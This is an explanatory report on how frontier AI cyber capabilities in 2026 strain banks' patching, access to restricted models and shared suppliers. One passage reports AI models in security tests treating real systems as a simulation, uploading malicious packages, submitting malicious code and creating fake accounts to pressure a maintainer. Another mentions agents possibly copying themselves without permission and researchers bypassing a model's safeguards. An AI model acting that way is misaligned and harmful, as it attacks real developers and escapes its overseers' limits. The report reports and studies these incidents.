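Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, prompted the warnings. The ESRB cited Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 as examples. It noted that the developers had trained these models to write good code, and that their skill at finding flaws was a by-product. Models trained specifically to find flaws would presumably be better at it.

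Organisations with early access to frontier models soon found vulnerabilities in large numbers. The Bank of England gave these examples:

- By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. It had reported 1,596 of them to the people who maintain 281 projects.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.
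- Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May update, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. AI models had found most of the problems.
- A frontier model found flaws that people had missed for years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in FFmpeg, a widely used and heavily tested piece of video software.

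Anthropic had reported only about 7% of the possible vulnerabilities it had found. The rest probably included false alarms and real flaws that nobody had yet checked. Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks sell AI and security products, so they benefit from impressive numbers. But Mozilla's figure is harder to dismiss because it counts bugs that Mozilla's engineers fixed.

These counts exaggerate the extra work for banks. Mozilla can put hundreds of fixes into one Firefox update, which a bank tests and installs once. A bank's workload therefore depends more on the number and size of updates than on the number of flaws. But a large update is harder to test because it changes more code, and one urgent flaw makes the whole update urgent.

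The discovery of flaws might slow once AI has found most of the old ones. The Bank advised firms not to count on this, and there was little sign of a slowdown in the autumn. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received patches for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

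### How a backlog grows

Suppose a bank's team can fix 120 software flaws a month, but 300 new ones are found. The backlog grows by 180 a month and reaches 1,080 after six months. If the team fixes flaws in the order they were found, a flaw found at that point would wait nine months.

The team would start with the most dangerous flaws. If 100 of the 300 were critical, it could fix all of those and 20 others. If 150 were critical, 30 critical flaws would go unfixed every month.

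The ESRB expected this kind of overload. Banks assess each vulnerability separately, considering the systems it affects, so assessment can become a bottleneck. Leaving minor flaws for later is also risky, because attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack.

AI can help attackers, but it can also help a bank's team by sorting reports, suggesting patches and running tests. However, the Bank of England pointed out that access to AI is not enough if the other steps still depend on people. If AI cuts assessment from two days to an hour, but approval, testing and installation still take eight days, the total falls only from ten days to about eight.

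### Repairs that cause outages

AI can cause trouble even if attackers get no better. The Bank argued that the growing number of patches could itself create systemic risk, because a rushed patch can stop a system from working. It expected errors and disruption to increase in all three of its scenarios, even the one in which defenders stay ahead.

The same team shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1% of its fixes break something.

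| Fixes a month | Share that break something | Failures a month | Monthly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1% | 1.2 | +180 |
| 300 | 1% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 360 | 1% | 3.6 | −60 |
| 360 | 2% | 7.2 | −60 |

Tripling the fixes from 120 to 360 triples the failures, even if the team works just as carefully. If the team saves time by testing less and the failure rate doubles, there are six times as many failures. If better automated testing cut the failure rate to a third of 1%, the team could make 360 fixes with no more failures than before.

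The ESRB likewise said that banks must choose between leaving themselves open to attack and testing less, which risks outages. The trade body UK Finance (2026) listed "change fatigue, testing constraints and outages" among the likely results of faster patching.

Most failures would be small. A bank can usually reverse a bad change within hours, and customers may not notice. The danger to the financial system comes from a failure in a payment system that has no substitute, or from a faulty update that many firms install at once, as happened with CrowdStrike's update in July 2024. The Bank argues convincingly that the risk would rise, but it did not estimate how often patches fail or how much more often they would fail under pressure.

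### Tests in simulated networks

Much of the evidence that AI can attack whole networks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small company. It has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

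Models from late 2025 completed an average of about 11 of this range's 32 steps (34%). In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all. An updated version completed the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two could easily be luck, but the improvement since late 2025 is too large to be.

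The updated Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had done that before.

Models get further when they can use more computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no point at which extra computing stopped helping. A long run of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, cost only about $85 at AISI's usual limit. That low price supports the ESRB's view that AI makes complex attacks affordable for more people, although newer models may cost more to run.

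These ranges were much easier to attack than a real bank. The models started with access to the network, and the designers had put vulnerabilities there. No security staff tried to stop the models, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In other ways the tests may have understated what AI can do, because AISI limited the models' computing power and gave them only simple tools.

### How long a task AI can complete

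METR, an independent research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. In 2020 the best models could only do tasks that take a person a few seconds. By 2025 they could do tasks that take several hours. The latest estimate in the Bank of England's July report was 16 hours, for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts.

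An AI model may work much faster than a human expert. In one AISI challenge, GPT-5.5 worked out how a program functioned in less than 11 minutes, a task that took a human expert about 12 hours.

In March 2025 METR estimated that task length had been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026 it had revised the doubling time for the period since 2023 to about four months, or eightfold growth a year. In February 2026 AISI estimated, using a stricter success rate of 80%, that the length of cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

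The exact figures are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can't show how much better the next model is. METR made its 16-hour estimate before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and before Anthropic released its latest models, so the estimate is probably too low for December 2026.

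### The tests in December 2026

AISI has since built harder ranges with the NCSC's advice. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking, so members of the public would not necessarily get the same help from them.

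After Zero Energy, it is much harder to object, as one reasonably could in July, that AI has only beaten weakly protected networks with known ways in. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wanted organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. That advice is sensible for a company website, but patching a bank's payment system that quickly raises the Bank of England's concern about hurried repairs.

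Tests on real products also showed rapid progress. The security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

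GPT-6 Astra was also the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety rules, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Under those rules, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The Bank of England had warned firms in July not to assume that the limits of AI would last, and several of those limits had disappeared within five months.

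### From a test to a defended bank

A bank is still harder to attack than most test networks. An attacker has to get in, avoid staff who watch for intruders, and understand systems that may be decades old and unlike anything outside the bank. To threaten financial stability, the attacker must also stop important services for longer than the bank and its customers can tolerate.

The Bank of England cited METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* as separate evidence that AI still struggled to work reliably and without detection. METR had studied whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could start running copies of themselves without permission inside the companies that developed them. It concluded that they plausibly could, but not robustly. This finding is only indirect evidence about attacks on banks, and several newer models have been released since.

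Security tests during the summer accidentally produced more direct evidence. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during the tests, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models saw evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and carried on. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

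AISI had a similar problem when it ran 122 tests with seven models between 25 and 28 July. It found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no harm from this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), but it had earlier called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

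These cases show that AI can break into some real organisations, even when nobody intended it to. They are weaker evidence that it can break into banks. Martin noted that in most cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A careful bank should block such methods, but a small company that writes software for the bank may not.

The Bank's caution was about *reliable* attacks, but attackers who can make many attempts don't need each one to be reliable. Suppose each attempt on a well-defended firm has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker who tries 200 firms once each has about an 87% chance of breaking into at least one. But the chance of breaking into two particular banks with one attempt each is one in 10,000. So cheap AI attacks could make incidents at single firms common long before they could stop several large banks at once.

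That calculation fails if the banks run the same vulnerable software, which is why both bodies were so concerned about shared suppliers.

### Attacks since July

In September software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC still had not seen such a rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities, although Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months.

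On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors reported incidents. In October attackers broke into the European Commission, reportedly with an AI hacking tool that the FBI said criminals and state-backed groups were using.

Martin's report did not identify any bank or other financial firm among the victims, and there was no confirmed case of an AI-enabled attack disrupting the financial system. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims don't always make attacks public and investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI.

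The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers mostly combined security-testing tools with cheap AI models to find old mistakes, such as forgotten keys. The tools were fast and thorough but easy to detect. The agency thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks, though future tools might be harder to detect.

So the attacks of autumn 2026 were different from the ones the ESRB feared most, in which AI discovers an unknown flaw or turns a new patch into an exploit before banks can react. The autumn attacks support the Bank's advice to get the basics right, but they don't refute the ESRB's warning, because the attackers the NCSC described were mostly not using the strongest models.

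Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders at first because automated defences were not yet mature enough to trust. An attacker can usually try again if its AI makes a mistake, but a bank's AI could cause an outage by shutting down a normal payment system it had mistaken for an infected one.

### Quantum-safe encryption

The Bank of England took the speed of AI progress as a sign that other technologies, such as quantum computing, might also advance faster than expected. Banks use encryption to keep messages secret and digital signatures to prove who sent them. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break many of the methods used today, so banks need to replace them with *post-quantum* methods, which rely on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer.

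The Bank told firms to start planning, because the change will take years. They first have to find out where they use encryption, including in software from suppliers. That work also helps them fix ordinary vulnerabilities, since a bank can't patch a program it doesn't know it has.

Three weeks after the Bank's report, AI exposed a problem with HAWK, one of the proposed replacements. HAWK, a method for digital signatures, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

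Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work needed to break it. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

HAWK was not in use, so no bank was in danger, and the result doesn't mean that the methods already approved as standards are weak. But it makes the Bank's advice to stay flexible more important. A bank may spend years moving to a new method and then find that AI has weakened it, so the bank needs to be able to replace the method without rebuilding its systems. Each replacement is another large software change, which will probably need many of the engineers already busy with patches.

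## Unequal access to the strongest models

A bank can find its own software flaws before attackers do if it has a model as good as theirs and enough staff to act on the results. In 2026 many banks lacked the model, and some lacked the staff as well. The ESRB's warning described three inequalities, which it called asymmetries:

- **Attackers and defenders:** AI reduces the money and skill that a complex attack requires. Defenders benefit more slowly, because they have to keep services running, follow rules and wait for suppliers.
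- **Well-resourced and poorly resourced firms:** Many of the costs of defence are the same whatever a firm's size, so they weigh more on small firms, which also struggle to hire specialists.
- **The EU and the countries that make the models:** Nearly all leading AI developers are based outside the EU, so foreign companies and governments decide when European firms can use a new model.

The ESRB thought the other two gaps caused the gap between firms. A small European bank may have fewer specialists and lack the newest tools to defend itself against attacks that are cheaper to launch.

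### Why attackers might gain more than defenders

The case for expecting attackers to gain more, as the two bodies made it between them, has four premises:

1. An attacker needs only one flaw that a bank has missed, while the bank has to find and fix many.
2. AI makes complex attacks cheaper, so more people can attempt them.
3. Testing, suppliers and old systems prevent banks from improving their defences as quickly.
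4. Attackers will get equally good models before banks have finished their repairs.

The first premise, which the Bank of England stated most clearly, is more convincing about break-ins than about serious damage. If a bank has 100 serious flaws and an independent 99% chance of fixing each one in time, there is a 63% chance that at least one stays open. But one flaw rarely gets an attacker all the way to a payment system. The attacker usually has to take more steps inside the network, and the bank may need to notice only one of them. If security staff have an independent 10% chance of spotting each of ten steps, they have a 65% chance of spotting the attacker at some point.

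The second premise has good support from the model tests. Suppose a gang has a 2% chance of stealing $1 million, which makes an attempt worth $20,000 on average. If the attempt costs $50,000 in skilled labour, the gang has no reason to try. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the gang makes an average profit of $19,000 per attempt, even though the bank's defences are no weaker.

Banks rely partly on others to fix flaws in their software. Suppliers may be slow to use AI to write patches, and the ESRB noted that some open-source projects can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Many old systems are also hard to secure because their designers did not have security in mind. However, banks can give a model their code and network plans and let it search openly, which is an advantage over attackers, who usually start outside the network and have to avoid detection.

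The fourth premise concerns whether a bank can find and fix the flaws that a model reveals before attackers get an equivalent model. Suppose attackers get one six months after the bank does. If the bank needs four months, it finishes in time, but if it needs nine, attackers have three months to exploit whatever is left.

### How the two bodies' forecasts differ

The ESRB expected attackers to have the advantage at first. In its analysis, it called their short- to medium-term advantage "decisive", while in its formal warning it said more cautiously that the gains for attackers were "likely to outweigh the benefits". It expected banks' defences to improve gradually over the next few years and thought that AI would help defenders more than attackers in the longer run, as earlier technologies had.

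In the Bank of England's scenarios, the outcome depends on how much further AI improves, how quickly attackers get it and how quickly firms speed up repairs. The best scenario requires all three to go well. In the worst, AI improves rapidly, attackers get it through leaks or open models, and firms adapt too slowly. In an intermediate scenario, large firms cope but trouble spreads through shared suppliers and weaker companies.

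Tests on simulated networks showed that AI had improved a great deal by December, so one condition for the Bank's best scenario no longer held. Attackers were also using more AI, though mostly cheap models and familiar methods. It is harder to tell how much faster banks have become at repairs. Events since July therefore fit the ESRB's forecast better than the Bank's best scenario, but no confirmed AI attack has disrupted the financial system, which is some evidence that defenders are keeping up. The Bank gave no probabilities, so it is hard to say whether events have proved it wrong.

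### How long restricted access can protect banks

Restricting a model protects banks only until attackers can get something equally good. The Bank of England warned that attackers might bypass a model's safeguards, take over an approved user's account or steal the model itself. They can also wait for a good *open-weight* model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models secret, which lets them monitor users and block misuse. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

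In July the Bank cited evidence from AISI that open-weight models might trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. AISI has also compared the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models. *Open-weight models*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI of its own findings, gives figures for general ability and cyber skills.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
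| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Bank of England | July 2026 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further behind in cyber skills than in general ability. For banks, a reasonable estimate of the lag is therefore about half a year, which is in the middle of the Bank of England's range.

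Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, so a lag of six or seven months would have ended in October or November. This is only a rough guide, because AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code it chose on the target. The best closed models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

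But an open-weight model can do harm before it catches up with the strongest models. In August the Chinese company Z.ai considered its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser before users received the repairs. The model identified the flaws from the repaired code, which Firefox's developers had already published. It produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is direct evidence for the ESRB's fear that patches would help attackers.

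Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. An attacker with $8,500 could make 100 attempts with Opus or more than 7,000 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts help an attacker who is looking for simple mistakes at thousands of companies, but they don't help with a step the model cannot do at all, and DeepSeek's model got less far than the others.

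Uren (2026), writing for the security publication Lawfare, goes too far in arguing that progress in open-weight models made the debate over access to Mythos moot. Defenders can fix many flaws in half a year if they have Mythos during that time. An organisation loses half of a six-month head start if it gets the model three months late, and all of it if it gets the model seven months late.

### Project Glasswing, Daybreak and the export controls

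Anthropic set up Project Glasswing and OpenAI set up Daybreak to give defenders a head start. The programmes let selected technology and security companies, financial institutions and governments use the newest models to find and fix flaws in important software. Glasswing's members included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Broadcom, according to Startmag, and JP Morgan also received Mythos in April.

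European officials soon objected. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that "all relevant institutions should have access" to prevent unfair competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A few days later, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to offer Mythos to European and British banks "soon". But European banks were still waiting in mid-May, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities that Andrew Bailey chairs. European authorities could learn from a briefing what to expect, but banks could not use it to find the flaws in their own software.

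The ESRB wrote that the programmes later admitted some EU institutions, though not in every member state. Then the US government intervened:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing members. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.
- **12 June:** The government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everybody.
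- **26 June:** The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that it had since trained a filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time.

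Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. But the speed of the shutdown matters more to banks than the dispute over the safeguards, since a bank that had built its repairs around Mythos 5 would have lost the model in one evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

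On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The ESRB's analysis, published a week later, still described access as revoked. It correctly reported that Anthropic had cited export controls, but did not reflect that those controls had been lifted.

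### What European banks can use now

Lifting the controls did not give European banks access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the US government to extend access to more Glasswing members in the US and abroad. A European bank might therefore still have to wait for both Anthropic and the US government, even though the formal licence requirement had ended.

Rees, a government adviser on AI, told Reuters that only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos by mid-July, and that most of those were the British operations of American banks. The head of one of Britain's largest banks said the big British lenders had no date for getting it. So the gap in access extended beyond the EU. Most banks in Britain could not use the strongest models, even though a government institute there tested them.

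The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Brussels had negotiated for months, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was already testing the model. ENISA can use it to study the threat and advise others, but it does not run banks' systems. The announcement concerned the agency, and it is unclear how many European banks could use a Mythos model themselves by December 2026.

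European banks have been able to use Fable 5 since 1 July, but it is a poor substitute for this purpose. Its filters block requests that could help either attackers or defenders, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities, and pass them to an older model. Anthropic made the filters stricter than in earlier releases, knowing they would stop many harmless requests. A bank's security team would probably trigger them often.

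### The case for European access

The ESRB called for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. Of the leading AI developers that European finance uses, only the French company Mistral has its headquarters in the EU.

The ESRB was concerned that a foreign government could use access as leverage over the EU, or permanently classify the models as *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Governments once controlled encryption exports in this way. The ESRB was also concerned that investors might charge European banks more for funding, or take their business elsewhere, if they came to think the banks were badly protected. Access in only a few member states would also give some European banks an advantage over others.

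The ESRB illustrated the dangers with three scenarios. In one, foreign intelligence services use AI to spy on large EU banks, which gradually lose business to competitors that know their plans. In another, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems and spreads false information to cause panic. In the third, criminals attack small banks and cryptocurrency companies. EU institutions lack authorised access to strong models in all three, but the ESRB did not describe what would have happened if they had it. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which is better evidence that early access helps defenders.

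Even with access to a foreign model, European banks would still depend on its developer. The ESRB excluded the wider question of Europe's digital autonomy from its analysis. *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, proposed that the ECB's bank supervisors lead a project to test euro area banks and use Mythos to build better defences, with Anthropic's help if possible. The project would make good use of scarce experts, but another export order could stop it overnight.

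Banks could keep an open-weight model as a backup. AISI noted that users can run such models on their own computers, without sending data to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw them. The best ones are Chinese and about half a year behind the strongest models in cyber skills, so a bank would have to check them carefully and accept weaker results. But they would keep working if the United States restricted its models again. Open-weight models make Europe less dependent on American companies, but they also shorten the head start that restricted access gives defenders.

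### Whether wider access would increase misuse

Every organisation that receives a powerful model adds employees who might misuse it and accounts that attackers might steal. If each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 22% with 50 organisations and 92% with 500.

This is a good reason to admit organisations gradually and check their security first, but a weaker reason to exclude large European banks, because supervisors already examine their security. Anthropic can monitor how a bank uses its model and close a stolen account, which is impossible with a downloaded model. Attackers can also use other models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

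The choice also depends on how much a new member could protect. A payment system or large bank can use the model to protect millions of customers, so the benefit probably outweighs the added risk. This is less clear for a small firm that would rarely use the model and might guard its account poorly. It may be safer for such firms to use a shared service that runs the model for them.

### Whether small firms are the weak link

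The ESRB warned that "the weakest link of the chain may affect the stability of the system". Small firms could be that link because defence has large fixed costs, such as software licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators. Suppose a basic programme costs £2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a bank that earns £10 billion and 5% for one that earns £40 million. If 50 small banks shared one programme at the same total cost, each would pay £40,000.

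The Bank of England pointed out that some small firms have simpler systems because they buy more of their software from suppliers. They have fewer programs of their own to repair, and a supplier that runs the software for them can install a patch for all its customers at once. But the Bank thought many small firms would still find it particularly difficult to adapt. They have fewer cyber specialists, are less able to install suppliers' fixes quickly, and can do little if a supplier is slow.

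A weak firm does not necessarily endanger the whole system. In the ESRB's scenario about criminals, one bank fails, several cryptocurrency companies suffer catastrophic damage, and worried customers move their money from small banks to large ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which raises their borrowing costs. Yet the financial system as a whole keeps working. Deposit insurance should also discourage many customers from leaving, although it does not help someone who needs to pay rent while the bank's systems are down.

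The comparison with a chain applies to firms that others cannot do without. Most customers of a small bank can eventually use another if it stops working, but the failure of a small company that provides software or payment connections to dozens of banks can stop all of them. That company may have no more security staff than the small bank. A firm's size is therefore a poor guide to the danger it poses, and supervisors also need to know who depends on it.

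## Shared AI, cloud and software suppliers

Many banks now rent computing from a few cloud companies, buy software from the same vendors and build on the same open-source code. Sharing saves money and can make each bank safer, but the Bank of England and the ESRB warned that one failure could stop many banks at once.

### Few suppliers, few substitutes and hidden components

*Concentration risk* is the risk that many firms fail together because they depend on the same thing. It can arise in three ways:

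- **Few suppliers:** Most banks rent computing from the same handful of cloud companies, so an outage at one of them affects a large part of the industry.
- **Few substitutes:** A bank may have many suppliers to choose from but need years to move from one to another. A central payment system may have no substitute at all.
- **A hidden component:** Competing products can contain the same piece of code. In December 2021 researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Thousands of products contained it, and many companies did not know which of theirs did.

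A bank that splits its computing between two cloud providers depends less on either, but this does not protect it if both use the same flawed component. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) therefore treat shared technology and shared suppliers as separate dangers in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper. They want authorities to identify the most important suppliers and work out whether banks could replace them.

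Banks also buy much of their AI from outside suppliers. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to these firms. This figure measures the firms' dependence on outside suppliers, but not whether they depend on the same few.

### How sharing changes the odds

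Suppose ten banks run separate systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month. There are 252 ways to pick five banks out of ten, so the chance that exactly five fail is:

252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

That is roughly two in 100 million. If all ten banks rely on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance that they all stop.

| In a given month | Ten separate systems | One shared supplier |
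|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank is down | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of banks down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more are down | About 2 in 100 million | 1% |

Each bank is down equally often in both cases, so a bank that thinks only of its own customers has no reason to avoid the supplier that everybody else uses. Adrian and colleagues similarly argue that firms may spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society, and that governments therefore need to step in.

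The example makes separate systems look safer than they are, because banks that run their own computers still use many of the same programs. The ESRB noted that financial firms often use the same or very similar technology. A flaw in a popular product could therefore lead to a cluster of successful attacks, whose size would depend on the product's market share.

AI makes flaws in shared software more dangerous, according to the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, a May 2026 article that the Bank of England cited in its July report. An attacker can use one flaw in a widely used program against many banks, and AI makes finding such flaws much faster and cheaper. The IMF added that finance shares digital infrastructure with energy, telecommunications and public services, so an attack could reach banks from outside the financial sector.

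In May, the IMF said two things still limited the danger: few people could use the strongest models, and specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source code because outsiders could not read it. It expected both protections to weaken quickly. Access is already less restricted, since anyone can now download models that are good at exploiting flaws. Specialised software was never fully protected, because it runs on ordinary operating systems, and Mythos had found flaws in every major one.

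### From an outage to a loss of confidence

A supplier's failure would do the most harm if it interrupted payments, clearing or settlement. *Settlement* is the final exchange of money for an asset such as a bond.

A failure at one bank's cloud supplier can leave other banks short of cash even if no bank has made a loss. For example, Bank A might owe Bank B £1 billion, B owe C £1 billion and C owe A £1 billion, while each has £200 million of spare cash. On a normal day they pass the money round until all three have paid. If A's cloud supplier fails, and A can receive payments but can't send them, B pays its £200 million to C, and C pays the £400 million it now has to A, which can't send it on. B and C have then run out of cash.

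Something similar happened in September 2001, when the attacks on New York damaged communications at Bank of New York. Money piled up in its account because it had trouble sending payments. The Federal Reserve lent other banks about $45 billion the day after the attacks, which kept payments moving. Central bank loans can cover a cash shortage caused by an outage, but they can't fix the outage.

An outage would also disrupt clearing. If a bank misses a margin call, the clearing house has to decide whether the bank is bankrupt or just offline. It can declare a default and sell the bank's positions, perhaps needlessly, or wait and risk that the bank can't pay. If settlement is disrupted, a fund that has sold gilts might not receive its cash, and might then have to sell something else to pay its lenders. An outage during a fall in share prices could make the fall worse.

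Customers and investors may also lose confidence, since they can't easily tell a harmless fault from a theft. The ESRB warned that repeated or simultaneous disruptions, even temporary ones, could make the system look fragile and lead people to move their money elsewhere. The IMF described a similar sequence, in which severe cyber losses strain banks' funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt other markets.

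Adrian and colleagues cited two operational failures that reached core markets. The Bank of England's settlement system failed for several hours in August 2023, which delayed house purchases. The TARGET system, which settles payments and securities trades in the euro area, broke down in February 2025. Neither failure caused a panic, which is good evidence that people will tolerate a halt of about a day. The two cases are not much evidence of how people would react to a halt of a week, or to one in which banks suspect that an attacker has altered their records.

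### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On Friday 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers from attackers. The update required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information when it had only 20, so Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have used. Because Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again every time they restarted.

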